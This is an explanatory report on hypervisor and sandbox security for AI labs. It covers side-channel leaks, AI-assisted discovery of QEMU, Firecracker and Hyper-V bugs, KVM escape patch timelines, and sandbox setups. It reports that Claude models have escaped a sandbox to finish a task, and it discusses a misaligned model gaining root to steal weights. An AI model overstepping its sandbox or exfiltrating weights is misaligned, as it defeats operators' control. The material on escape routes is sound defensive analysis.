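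### Keeping guest memory out of the hypervisor's reach

A standard Linux kernel has a "direct map", a range of its own addresses that covers all of the server's physical memory. This is convenient, but it lets a stray speculative read in KVM reach the memory of any guest on the server.

AWS leaves guests' memory out of this map. The Nitro Hypervisor doesn't need its own address for a page's contents to assign the page to a guest. It only has to write the page's physical address into the guest's second-stage table. If the processor guesses wrongly during a lookup, it finds no translation for the guest's page and can't load its contents. The researchers also found that AWS doesn't store guests' register values where standard KVM does.

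The researchers did not check every place where guest data might remain, such as the hypervisor's working memory or input and output buffers. AWS has not published a full list of what it leaves out, and they urged it to publish one because its security depends on those details.

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* claims that this separation gave Nitro "natural immunity" to L1TF. That is a little too strong. AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) reports that the company added further protections to all its EC2 hosts when Intel announced the flaw. Separation limits what the hypervisor can load into the cache, but it doesn't clear data that another guest has left there. This matters for AWS's cheaper "burstable" instances, which can take turns on the same core. AWS clears the core's state between them.

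### Mapping less memory versus running less code

Two hypothetical hypervisors each run on a server where a lab's guest keeps an encryption key in page 9,000 of memory. The small hypervisor has 20,000 lines of code and one lookup that an attacker can misuse, and its page tables cover all of the server's memory. The large one has 200,000 lines and ten such lookups, but its page tables cover only its own data.

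An attacker can leak the key from the small hypervisor because one lookup can load page 9,000. None of the large hypervisor's ten lookups can reach that page. Cutting the small hypervisor to 10,000 lines would help only if the developers happened to delete the lookup that loads the page.

An attacker could instead look for an ordinary bug that lets them run code in the hypervisor. The large hypervisor probably has more of these bugs. An attacker who exploits one can add page 9,000 to the page tables and read the key, so leaving the page out at first provides little protection.

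Running less code therefore mainly defends against escapes, while mapping less memory mainly defends against leaks. But the two are connected, because a hypervisor that copies guests' network packets and disk blocks has to access their memory often. Hertogh and colleagues note that shared input and output buffers are hard to leave out of such a hypervisor's page tables. Nitro's cards do that copying, so its hypervisor has less need to access guests' memory. AWS's smaller host probably made it easier to separate that memory from the hypervisor, although Google's address space isolation shows that a provider can add some separation to a much larger kernel.

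### VMScape: leaking the monitor's memory

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack on the virtual machine monitor. It exploits the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which code will run next based on code that ran earlier. On affected processors, code that ran in a guest can influence the predictions made for the monitor.

A guest first runs code that trains the predictor to expect a jump to a particular address. It then requests an operation that the monitor must handle. When the monitor reaches a jump of its own, the processor briefly follows the false prediction and runs existing monitor code that should not run at that point. If that code reads secret data, it can leave traces that the guest detects by timing.

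The team used this to read memory from an unmodified QEMU process on a server with an AMD Zen 4 processor, at 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract on Semiconductor Engineering. Finding and leaking a disk encryption key took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. The attack is much faster than L1TF Reloaded, but reading a terabyte would still take about 1,000 years.

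VMScape exposes less memory than L1TF Reloaded did on Google Cloud. The attacker reads the memory of the monitor process that serves their own guest. That process normally can't access other customers' memory, so the risk to them comes from any shared secrets the provider keeps in it.

The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* warns that an ordinary program in a guest may be able to use the monitor to attack that guest's kernel. This also matters to a lab that runs untrusted code inside its own guest, because an AI agent confined to a restricted account might then read secrets that belong to the rest of the guest.

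Earlier fixes didn't protect the monitor because Linux cleared the predictor only when it switched from one process to another, and a guest and its monitor belong to the same process. NVD's *CVE-2025-40300 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, notes that existing fixes protected KVM itself. Moving device code out of the kernel, as Google did, limits the damage from ordinary bugs, but it left that code without the protection of the processor fixes.

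Linux now clears the predictor after a guest has run and before the monitor runs. The slowdown depends on how often the guest uses its monitor. In measurements published on LWN, a Linux developer found that single-connection transfers between guest and host were slowed by 10.4% to 12.5% on an Intel Emerald Rapids server. Clearing only the recent history of jumps gave results from 1.5% slower to 1.3% faster, but this is sufficient only on some Intel processors. A host that sends most requests straight to an offload card should slow down less.

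The fix is in the host kernel, so it also covers other monitors that run as ordinary processes on KVM, including Firecracker. Firecracker's small size doesn't stop the processor from making bad predictions. It also didn't prevent leaks when Weissman and colleagues tested Firecracker against Medusa, a group of attacks that read leftover data from buffers inside a core. One combination of attack and victim leaked data only under Firecracker, not when the same programs ran directly on the server. Turning off the second hardware thread in each core stopped only one of the four leaks they found in Firecracker guests.

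### Fixes that depend on the processor maker

Intel can't repair L1TF in existing processors with microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a chip. Newer processors have a hardware fix, so a provider has to replace its older servers or keep working around the flaw. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose instance types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types might still run on affected processors. The number of servers involved is not public.

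Linux's developers could write the fix for VMScape themselves, but only by using commands that Intel and AMD had built into their processors, and they needed to know which command each chip required. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) recommends three methods for different processor generations. VMScape affects all of AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, although Kaspersky reports that AMD's memory encryption for confidential guests adds some protection.

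Processor flaws can crash servers as well as leak data. Google Cloud's *Google researchers discover 'Reptar,' a new CPU vulnerability* describes an Intel flaw that let a guest crash its host and every other guest on it. Google found the flaw, reported it to Intel and protected its own servers before it endangered customers. A provider that learns of a flaw early can protect its servers early, whatever the size of its hypervisor. AWS, for example, was in the small group that worked on Spectre and the related Meltdown flaw before their disclosure in 2018.

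Hertogh and colleagues expect more attacks like theirs because researchers keep finding processor flaws that leak data within a core, including one on AMD in 2025. They suggest running the hypervisor on different cores from the guests, which would protect both host and guest data from all such leaks. But they know of no measurements of how well this works with more than one guest on a server.

A lab can instead rent a whole server, which removes the co-tenant, or choose an instance type whose processors have the hardware fix for L1TF. Newer processors may still have other flaws, and the lab would again need the processor maker to explain them and the provider to install fixes.

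## Hypervisor bugs found with AI

Wilhelm needed several weeks in 2021 to turn one KVM flaw into a working escape. In 2026 an AI model wrote working attacks on the Linux kernel in less than a day. Companies also reported that year that they had used AI to find bugs in Firecracker, QEMU and Hyper-V.

### Claude Mythos Preview and an unnamed monitor

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so capable at attacking software that the company first gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used it to search for bugs. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting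 bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. A final copy discarded reports of trivial bugs.

This search found a flaw in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in an "unsafe" operation, which the compiler can't check. It let a hostile guest write into the monitor's memory on the host, outside the area the guest was allowed to use.

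Nobody helped Mythos Preview after the first prompt. Carlini and colleagues judged that an attacker could easily use the flaw to disrupt the host, and might be able to use it as one step in a longer attack. The model could not produce a working exploit, and Carlini and colleagues don't explain why.

They withheld the monitor's name because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. They published a cryptographic fingerprint of their evidence so they could later prove they had it in April.

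The monitor may be Firecracker, a Rust program that AWS runs in production. AWS published its advisory on CVE-2026-5747, a PCI flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported, on the same day as Anthropic's April post. As of November 2, 2026, this was also the only virtual machine monitor bug among the published CVEs on Anthropic's public list of flaws its models have found. But the list doesn't identify it as the bug from the post, and other production monitors are also written in Rust. If the monitor is Firecracker, AWS has fixed the flaw; otherwise, the public record doesn't show whether anyone has.

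### Calif's QEMU escape

On April 28, 2026, the security company Calif published an escape from QEMU that its researchers had built with Claude. The researchers started with UTM, a program for running virtual machines on Macs, because it included an outdated copy of QEMU (Ryan A., 2026, *QEMU and UTM Escape*). They asked Claude to look for flaws that QEMU's developers had fixed since that version, and for new ones.

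Claude found a flaw in QEMU's emulated graphics device. When a guest requested a very large image, QEMU's calculation of the memory needed overflowed, so QEMU reserved too little. It still recorded the image's full width, so later checks let the guest write far past the end of the reserved memory. The faulty calculation was harmless until 2023, because a graphics library reserved the memory and did its own check. That year, QEMU's developers changed QEMU to reserve the memory itself, which turned off the library's check.

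The researchers chose the target, wrote about a dozen short prompts and told Claude when the attack crashed under UTM. Claude wrote about 1,500 lines of code that ran in a guest and opened the calculator on the host. It combined QEMU's graphics, remote-display and networking code to read the host process's memory, a method the researchers had not seen published. It also adapted the attack to Linux hosts with Arm processors.

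The attack works only if QEMU's remote-display server is on. Ryan A. says it is on by default in common server software such as Proxmox and OpenStack, but not in UTM. On a Mac, the attacker would need a second bug to escape Apple's application sandbox. Firecracker has no graphics device, and Google's hosts don't run QEMU, so neither had this flaw.

Someone had already reported the bug through the Zero Day Initiative. QEMU's developers fixed it in version 11.0.0, released a week before Calif published, but not in the older 10.x versions. Claude had been told to look for fixes, and this one was public, but Ryan A. can't tell from the transcript whether Claude worked backward from the fix to build the escape or found the bug independently.

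### Microsoft's MDASH and Hyper-V

Microsoft built an AI system called MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", to search its own code for bugs. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, it uses more than 100 specialized AI agents and several language models. Some agents map the code an attacker can reach, others look for flaws in it, and a third group generates arguments for and against each suspected flaw. The system then merges duplicate reports and tries to build an input that triggers each bug.

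Microsoft introduced MDASH in May 2026 with a list of 16 Windows vulnerabilities the tool had helped find, none of them in Hyper-V. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* lists ten more from June, including three in Hyper-V: CVE-2026-45607, CVE-2026-45641 and CVE-2026-47652. All three probably let a guest attack the host. Microsoft classifies CVE-2026-47652 there as a buffer overflow, which matches Action1's account but not STAR Labs'.

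People contributed to this work. MORSE, the Microsoft team credited with two of the three flaws, works with the developers of MDASH. Microsoft doesn't explain how they divided the tasks or say whether MDASH built a working escape from Hyper-V. MDASH is weakest at building an input that triggers a bug. That stage accounted for 34 of its 52 failures on a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities.

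Microsoft's engineers also use MDASH on Azure's virtualization software. They could fix any flaws found there without publishing them, so MDASH may have found more than the three published Hyper-V bugs.

### The KVM escapes of 2026

An OpenAI model helped pwn.ai's researchers find PwnEscape, but it is unclear whether Kim used AI to find ITScape, Januscape or Zapscape. The dates of Kim's discoveries are not evidence of AI use, because Wilhelm found a comparable KVM flaw in 2021, before AI models could help find such flaws.

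Anthropic's list includes two Linux kernel flaws, CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074, but none in KVM. Each lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. A guest can't begin an escape with either, but an attacker who had already taken over a monitor might use one to finish an escape if the monitor's system-call filter allowed the necessary calls.

The table compares the bugs in which AI is known to have had a part.

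| Target | AI system | What people did | Furthest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed monitor | Claude Mythos Preview | Wrote the first prompt | Memory corruption, but no working exploit |
| Firecracker's PCI code | A Claude model, version not given | Reported the bug to AWS; other help not described | Memory corruption, but no public escape |
| QEMU's graphics device | Claude, version not given | Chose the target and wrote about a dozen prompts | Code execution in the monitor process |
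| Hyper-V (three bugs) | MDASH | Worked with the system; division of labor not given | No public escape |
| Linux networking (PwnEscape) | An OpenAI model | Analyzed the code with the model's help | Memory leak on a live service and code execution on test machines |

Anthropic, Calif and Microsoft don't say how much it cost to find any of these bugs. The nearest figure is for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, on which a thousand of Anthropic's runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

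### From a public fix to a working attack

A published fix helps attackers because it shows them where the bug was. Carlini and colleagues tested how well Mythos Preview could use this information. They gave it a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each of these, it then tried to write an attack that would give an ordinary user administrator rights. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

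The team described two of these attacks in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues estimate that such work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per bug.

Both attacks start from a program running directly on the machine, so neither is an escape from a virtual machine. Such a program can make many more kinds of request to the kernel than a guest can. Both attacks need a network-administration privilege that most hardened machines don't grant. No published case shows AI turning a hypervisor fix into an escape within hours, but given the kernel results, providers can't safely assume that it would take weeks.

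The time attackers need to write an exploit matters even to a provider that patches quickly. Suppose a provider patches its last host five days after a fix becomes public. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit from the fix, every host is patched before they finish. If they need half a day, the last host is exposed for four and a half days.

Linux's developers publish KVM fixes as source code, so an AI model can read exactly what changed. Microsoft distributes Hyper-V fixes as compiled programs, which used to give some protection because they are hard to read. But Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and Anthropic has used this to find flaws in closed-source operating systems and browsers.

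AWS doesn't distribute the Nitro Hypervisor, so attackers can't compare versions before and after a fix. This gives AWS an advantage when a flaw is in code that only it uses. But if the flaw also exists in public KVM code, attackers could use the Linux fix to help them attack both systems.

### Could AI find every bug in a small host?

A small monitor takes less time to search for bugs than a large one, but the price of searching is a weak reason to prefer it. Suppose a small monitor has 100 source files and a large one has 2,000, and a provider runs the model once on each file. At $20 per run, roughly what Anthropic paid per run to search OpenBSD, one pass would cost $2,000 for the small monitor and $40,000 for the large one. A big provider could easily afford either, and so could many attackers.

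The work of repairing bugs is a stronger reason to keep the host small. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and that some developers asked the company to slow down. If a smaller host has fewer bugs, its developers have fewer reports to check and fewer fixes to test, so each fix can reach the servers sooner. A provider's own engineers may work faster than volunteers. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

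An AI search may not find every bug, because a better model may find flaws that an earlier one missed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Microsoft tried newer models on the 52 benchmark cases that MDASH had failed, and they solved between 19 and 23 of them. A search may therefore find nothing only because the model wasn't good enough. New features can also introduce bugs, as PCI support did in Firecracker, so a provider would have to search again after each change.

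Some bugs are hard to confirm even when a model finds them. A testing tool can automatically detect a program writing outside its permitted memory. But when a hypervisor gives one guest's page to another guest, nothing may crash, and someone has to know that the rules forbid it. Carlini and colleagues note that their near-perfect way of checking reports doesn't work for logic errors of this kind. As long as its assumptions hold, AWS's proof of its isolation engine rules out such errors in the operations it covers, so even a better model won't find any there.

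### Subtle bugs and second bugs

Microsoft (2026) reported in May that advanced AI models were finding more problems, mostly of familiar types, in code its engineers had already studied closely. One bug found by MDASH, in a Windows service that manages encrypted connections, involved six source files. Two parts of the program were each written as if they owned the same piece of memory, so both freed it. The best clue was another part of the code that handled the same situation correctly.

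Human reviewers find such bugs more easily in a small program because they can keep more of it in mind. AI probably reduces this advantage of small programs, since many agents can read a large program in parallel.

A small monitor may still make it harder for an attacker to turn a bug into an escape. Calif's attack needed QEMU's remote-display server as well as the faulty graphics device, and Firecracker has neither. Mythos Preview had only the unnamed monitor's own code to work with and failed to produce an escape. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the bugs differed and the unnamed monitor's size is unknown.

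AI may also weaken the protection that a provider gets from confining its monitor. Confinement means that an attacker needs a second bug, which used to take a lot of skilled work to find. Mythos Preview has combined two, three or four Linux flaws into a single working attack in nearly a dozen cases. Carlini and colleagues expect defenses to lose much of their value if they only make an attack tedious, but to remain useful if they block a step completely. A system-call filter that keeps an attacker in a confined monitor away from the faulty kernel code is therefore better protection than the difficulty of finding a second bug.

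## Which cloud hosts the 2026 KVM bugs reached and how fast they were repaired

If an attacker can turn a public fix into a working attack within a day, a lab's safety depends heavily on how quickly its provider installs that fix. The three KVM escapes that Hyunwoo Kim published in summer 2026 allow some comparison of providers, because the faulty code was public and several companies wrote about their repairs. Google was still patching its servers for Januscape 17 days after the fix became public, but it finished patching them for Zapscape within 17 days. AWS appears to have published nothing on whether Januscape affected its Nitro servers.

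### From a private report to a repaired host

A KVM fix goes through several steps before it protects a host. The finder reports the bug privately, and a developer adds a fix to the main Linux source code, where anyone can read it. Linux's maintainers copy the fix into "stable" kernels, the versions they keep supporting for everyday use. Distributions such as Debian then build and test their own packages. Finally, the operator has to get the repaired kernel running on each host. A provider with its own kernel engineers can take the fix straight from the source code without waiting for a distribution.

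Kim gives the dates of the source fixes for ITScape and Zapscape, and The Hacker News (2026) gives the dates of most of the steps for Januscape. The Amazon Linux entries in the table come from three AWS pages: *ALAS2023-2026-1894* (2026), *CVE-2026-64561* (2026) and the matching page on Januscape. Red Hat (2026) recorded the public notice and demonstration for Zapscape.

| Date in 2026 | Bug | Event |
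|---|---|---|
| June 5 | ITScape | Source fix |
| June 11 | ITScape | Kim discloses the bug |
| June 19 | Januscape | Source fix |
| June 22 | ITScape | AWS issues an Amazon Linux update whose advisory lists the bug |
| July 4 | Januscape | Linux's maintainers release seven fixed stable kernels |
| July 5 | Januscape | Debian releases a fix for some of its versions |
| July 6 | Januscape | Kim discloses the bug; Google announces that it is patching its hosts |
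| July 20 to 27 | Januscape | AWS fixes five Amazon Linux kernel packages, with two still to come |
| July 21 | Zapscape | Source fix |
| August 4 | Zapscape | Linux's developers publish a CVE notice |
| August 5 | Zapscape | All five affected Amazon Linux kernel packages still lack a fix |
| August 6 | Zapscape | Kim's working demonstration is public by this date |
| August 7 | Zapscape | Google announces that it has repaired its hosts |

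Kim reported the bugs privately before they were fixed in the source code. For ITScape and Zapscape, Kim also warned a private mailing list for Linux distributions, under an agreement to keep the details secret until a set date.

An attacker who watched Linux's source code could have noticed Januscape well before July 6, because the title of the June 19 fix includes the words "use-after-free". The title of the Zapscape fix reveals less, mentioning only a change in the order of two steps. In that fix's longer description, which AWS reproduces, Linux's developers trace the underlying mistake to 2008 and explain that it became dangerous in 2020. They also plan to fix a related weakness separately, so hosts may need another update.

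### What Google's bulletins establish

On the day Kim disclosed Januscape, Google published bulletin GCP-2026-046 and rated the bug "High/S0". Google wrote in the bulletin that it "is deploying" live patches across all Compute Engine servers, but further down it wrote that live patching and monitoring "have been implemented globally". Both statements can be true if Google had started patching everywhere but had not finished.

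On that reading, the last Google host received the fix at least 17 days after June 19. Google doesn't give the final date. An attacker who rented a suitable guest on an unpatched host could have crashed the host with Kim's public code, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes to work.

Google reported in bulletin GCP-2026-052 that by August 7 it had repaired all Intel and AMD hosts affected by Zapscape. That was 17 days after the source fix, so the repair took at most 17 days from then. Google probably worked faster the second time, but the bulletins don't show by how much.

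A bulletin's publication date is a poor guide to when a flaw was repaired. On October 26, Google Cloud published a bulletin about a Compute Engine flaw that let users copy disk data without permission. Google had patched it 56 days earlier, on August 31. For a flaw in another service, Application Integration, the gap was 103 days. Google published the Januscape bulletin before it had finished the repair, so a lab that relies on Google's bulletin dates could date a repair too late or too early.

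None of Google's bulletins from February 20 to August 7 mentions ITScape, although Google rents out Arm servers and published a bulletin on June 9 about a flaw in some Arm processors. Its Arm hosts may not have had the bug, or Google may have patched them without announcing it.

### How much warning Google had

Google may have learned of Januscape earlier than other providers, because Kim used the bug in Google's kvmCTF contest before anyone had patched it. When Google announced the contest in 2024, it said it would receive the details of a new bug only after a public fix, at the same time as other Linux users. Google would still have learned from a successful entry that someone could escape from a fully patched KVM host.

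From June 19, Google could also have connected the winning entry to a particular line of code. Other providers could read the same fix, but they lacked the contest result showing that it closed a complete escape. Levrard (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* that staff at the French provider OVHcloud received the alert on July 7. Google may therefore have had a head start of up to 18 days over OVHcloud.

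This makes Google's speed hard to judge. If its engineers started work on June 19, they needed more than two weeks to reach every host. If they waited for the stable kernels of July 4, they had been working for only two days when the bulletin appeared.

### Guests that never used nested virtualization

Google warned in its July bulletin that any x86 guest, "whether nested or non-nested", was potentially exposed if it ran on an Intel server that supported nested virtualization.

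An AI lab that had disabled the feature in all its own guests was therefore still at risk from any co-tenant that enabled it.

To avoid the risk before the patch, the lab would have needed a server with no other customers on it, or one where Google didn't offer nested virtualization to anyone. A customer can get either by choosing the right machine type, but has to do so in advance, because once a bug is public, moving a large training run to different hardware may take longer than waiting for the provider's fix.

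Google's July bulletin mentions only Intel servers, although the faulty code also runs on AMD. The reason may be that Google did not offer nested virtualization on its AMD hosts. In August, however, Google reported repairing both Intel and AMD hosts affected by Zapscape, and it did not explain the difference.

### Repairing a kernel while guests run

A provider can use a live patch to repair a host's kernel without restarting the host or moving its guests. The provider loads a corrected copy of the faulty function into the running kernel and redirects calls from the old copy to the new one. The Januscape fix suits this method because it adds a single comparison to one function. However, a live patch does not remove an attacker who has already broken in.

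Live patching is especially useful for AI labs, since providers can't easily move guests that use GPUs, but it doesn't work equally well on every host. Lisko reports in *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* that DigitalOcean, a cloud provider popular with small companies, live-patched most of its servers for Januscape. Several hundred hosts had older kernels, so the company moved guests off some, upgraded others and wrote a separate patch. In August it had to update its servers again because of a leak in AMD processors.

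OVHcloud chose not to use live patching. It objected that live patching requires a kernel to allow changes to its own running code, which weakens the kernel's defenses and can make a break-in harder to detect. A faulty live patch could also destabilize the whole fleet at once. The company refused to wait for official patched kernels either, because it could not control the schedule.

OVHcloud's engineers instead repaired tens of thousands of machines over a week, and accepted that some customers would notice. That week is not directly comparable to Google's 17 days because the two figures have different starting points. OVHcloud received its alert on July 7, so a week-long repair would have ended about 25 days after the source fix at the earliest.

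### Reading 127 GB from a DigitalOcean host

A later KVM bug showed how much host memory a slow repair could expose. In November 2026 the security firm Terra Security published CVE-2026-99312, which can leave a guest using a page table that the host has already freed. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reports that the researchers used it from their own guest to read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory.

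A model with 60 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 120 GB. An attacker could target the weights directly with a bug like this one, but not with the much slower processor leaks.

The researchers also showed that a guest could change the host's memory, but they ran that test on their own server. The bug affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualization turned on. Many of the cloud providers that Terra surveyed had not enabled it on AMD hosts, so they were not vulnerable.

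DigitalOcean heard about the bug through its bounty program. KVM's maintainers received a report on October 21 and merged a fix on November 2. The first stable kernels with the fix came out on November 17, and Terra published its research the next day. By November 19 DigitalOcean had live-patched its fleet and told customers they didn't need to act. As with Google and kvmCTF, paying for bug reports may have given the provider time to prepare.

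A 2022 security fix introduced this bug. Linux's developers were repairing another flaw in nested virtualization and forgot to restore one pointer. Providers that installed the fix promptly therefore got the new bug sooner.

### AWS, Azure, Oracle and the GPU clouds

AWS appears to have issued no bulletin on whether Januscape affected the Nitro Hypervisor, which contains part of KVM. The lack of a bulletin is not evidence either way.

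AWS's dates for Amazon Linux don't settle the matter, because AWS maintains the Nitro Hypervisor separately and could have repaired it earlier or later.

Amazon's engineers knew that this part of KVM was risky. In March 2026 Sandipan Roy told a security mailing list that two of them, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, had used fuzzing to find another use-after-free bug in KVM's shadow paging. A guest with nested virtualization could use the bug to corrupt the host kernel's memory. AWS had begun offering nested virtualization on ordinary instances the month before, and Demi Marie Obenour asked on the list whether the discovery came out of that work. If it did, Nitro may share some of this code. But Amazon also maintains KVM for Amazon Linux users, which would be reason enough to test it.

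If Nitro uses KVM's shadow-paging code, the instance types at risk are those that support nested virtualization, all of which run on Intel processors. Zapscape has an extra requirement on Intel, so Nitro could have had the Januscape bug without being vulnerable to Zapscape.

Azure's ordinary hosts run Hyper-V, not KVM, so attackers could not use any of these bugs to break into them. Azure customers who run KVM inside their own guests still have to patch it themselves. Otherwise, someone in an inner guest could break into the outer one.

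Oracle's Linux distribution follows Red Hat's kernel updates, but the dates of those updates don't show when Oracle repaired its cloud hosts. A lab that rents from CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specializes in GPUs, also can't assume that CoreWeave kept to Google's schedule. Before asking about patches, a lab should find out whether it shares its server with other customers. A lab that rents a whole server does not, but if it runs KVM there, it is responsible for patching KVM itself.

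### Hosts that customers run themselves

Customers of Google and DigitalOcean did not have to install anything, but they could not check the host's kernel directly. Kim advises tenants to ask their provider whether it has applied the ITScape fix.

Companies that run their own KVM hosts had more control but often waited longer for a fix. By July 6, Debian had fixed Januscape in its trixie release but not in the older bookworm and bullseye. SUSE was still testing its updates. AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux are built from Red Hat's code, so their users had to wait for Red Hat's fix.

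The delay affected some small clouds too. Cozystack is open-source software for building a cloud that runs on Talos Linux. Each tenant's cluster consists of virtual machines on shared hosts. Two days after the fixed stable kernels came out, Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos was vulnerable and that no fixed release existed. Operators could only turn off nested virtualization. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) reported that a fixed version of Talos arrived later in July, and told operators to undo the workaround and upgrade.

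Operators who ran their own hosts had a workaround on July 6. If their guests didn't need nested virtualization, they could turn it off across the whole host without waiting for a new kernel. Google's customers didn't have that control over the host.

Severity scores for the same bug varied, which made it unclear how quickly operators needed to act. AWS scored Januscape 7.0. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, calculated 8.4 for Ubuntu under a newer version of the scale and had seen scores as high as 9.3. The gap was wider for the November bug. Linux's CVE team scored it 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 because it assumed the bug could only disrupt a host. An operator who relied on Red Hat's score might have postponed the update, even though researchers had already used the bug to read a commercial host's memory.

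Debian's stable releases still lacked the November fix on November 21, according to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*. By then DigitalOcean had repaired its fleet. Linux's CVE team notes that KVM turns on nested virtualization by default on AMD, so operators who had never changed the setting could be vulnerable.

After an operator installs a fixed kernel package, the old kernel keeps running until the host restarts or receives a live patch. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)*, written for hosting companies that use VirtFusion's management software, tells operators to patch and reboot affected hosts as a priority. Distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the version number of the fixed stable release, so operators have to check the package's list of changes to confirm that it includes the fix.

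## How far a smaller host lowers an AI lab's dependence on patches

In its KVM bulletins in the summer of 2026, Google said Compute Engine customers didn't need to do anything, but it advised anyone who ran their own hypervisor to update its Linux kernel as soon as their distribution released a fix. Both instructions may apply to a frontier AI lab, which rents servers whose hosts the provider patches and also runs sandboxes for AI agents on hosts it may have to patch itself.

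### The lab as tenant and as operator

Anthropic uses more than one million of AWS's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. Amazon says Project Rainier, the cluster it launched with Anthropic, consists of EC2 servers. OpenAI rents GPU servers that CoreWeave manages. As a tenant in these arrangements, a lab can't replace the firmware, the offload cards or any hypervisor underneath its guests.

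Both labs also run code they don't trust. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the OpenAI team that builds sandboxes for training and for products such as ChatGPT and Codex. During training, a model writes code, a sandbox runs it and a grader scores the result, so the lab needs many sandboxes at once. Bhardwaj warns that if a misaligned model gained root on this infrastructure, it could attack the infrastructure or release OpenAI's model weights.

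Anthropic runs Claude's code for claude.ai users in gVisor, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*. gVisor is a Google program that handles most of an application's system calls itself, so fewer of them reach the host's kernel. Anthropic has to keep gVisor and the software around it up to date.

A lab whose agents run in virtual machines doesn't always operate the hypervisor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. Apple or Microsoft writes the fixes, and the user has to install them. Companies that build on Claude Managed Agents can run their agents' code in Firecracker guests that AWS manages, as AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* explains. Those companies depend on AWS to patch Firecracker.

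A lab can also have both roles on one server if it runs Firecracker inside an ordinary EC2 guest, a use of AWS's nested virtualization that daily.dev lists. The lab then patches Firecracker and KVM inside its guest, while AWS patches the hypervisor underneath. An agent that escaped from Firecracker would reach the lab's guest and need a second escape to reach AWS's other customers.

### Who could attempt an escape

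Januscape requires root access in a guest, and the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* points out that anyone who rents a guest normally has it. To steal another customer's weights from memory, an attacker also needs a guest on the same server, which the attacker cannot get if that customer has sole use of the server.

Many large GPU customers already have sole use of their machines. Almost all of CoreWeave's customers take whole machines with four or eight GPUs, so the company rents them as bare metal with no hypervisor, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. Nebius and Crusoe don't split their GPU machines either, but they still run a virtual machine on each one, partly because virtual machines are faster to set up. A customer who escaped the virtual machine would control a server that holds nobody else's guests. The provider would still have to worry about its management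 network and about altered firmware that might harm the next customer.

Assigning accelerators directly to guests also limits sharing. Bhardwaj notes that a directly assigned GPU can serve only one sandbox at a time, although some GPUs can appear to the host as several smaller devices. A guest that takes every accelerator in a server probably has no co-tenants, because the provider has little left to rent, but a guest that takes one of eight GPUs may share the server with seven other guests.

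A customer with a server to itself still shares the network with other customers. CoreWeave moved the work of separating customers' networks onto offload cards, according to NVIDIA, which makes the cards. A flaw in those cards could therefore matter even on a server with no hypervisor. SemiAnalysis found security at smaller GPU clouds poor enough to publish a separate article about it.

Sole use of a host also doesn't protect a lab from code it chooses to run. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. The safest arrangement is to keep model weights and passwords off the sandbox hosts, so an escape exposes less.

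| Arrangement | Who patches the hypervisor or sandbox | Whose code could attempt an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guest on a shared server | The provider | Any co-tenant's |
| Guest that fills a whole server | The provider | Only the lab's own |
| Bare-metal server | The lab, if it runs guests there | Only the lab's own |
| Sandboxes on the lab's own hosts | The lab | AI agents' and users' |
| Firecracker sandboxes managed by AWS | AWS | Agents', and other customers' if they share the host |

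### Counting exposed days

A simple model shows how the design of a host and the speed of repairs combine:

*exposed days per year = reachable escape bugs per year × days each stays open after it becomes known*

The figures in this table are illustrative. The 17 days is the longest Google could have taken to repair its hosts after Zapscape's source fix. The bug counts are invented because one summer of KVM escapes is too little data to estimate a yearly rate.

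| Host | Reachable bugs per year | Days open | Exposed days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, repaired slowly | 3 | 17 | 51 |
| Small, repaired slowly | 0.5 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Large, repaired quickly | 3 | 2.83 | 8.5 |
| Small, repaired quickly | 0.5 | 2.83 | 1.4 |

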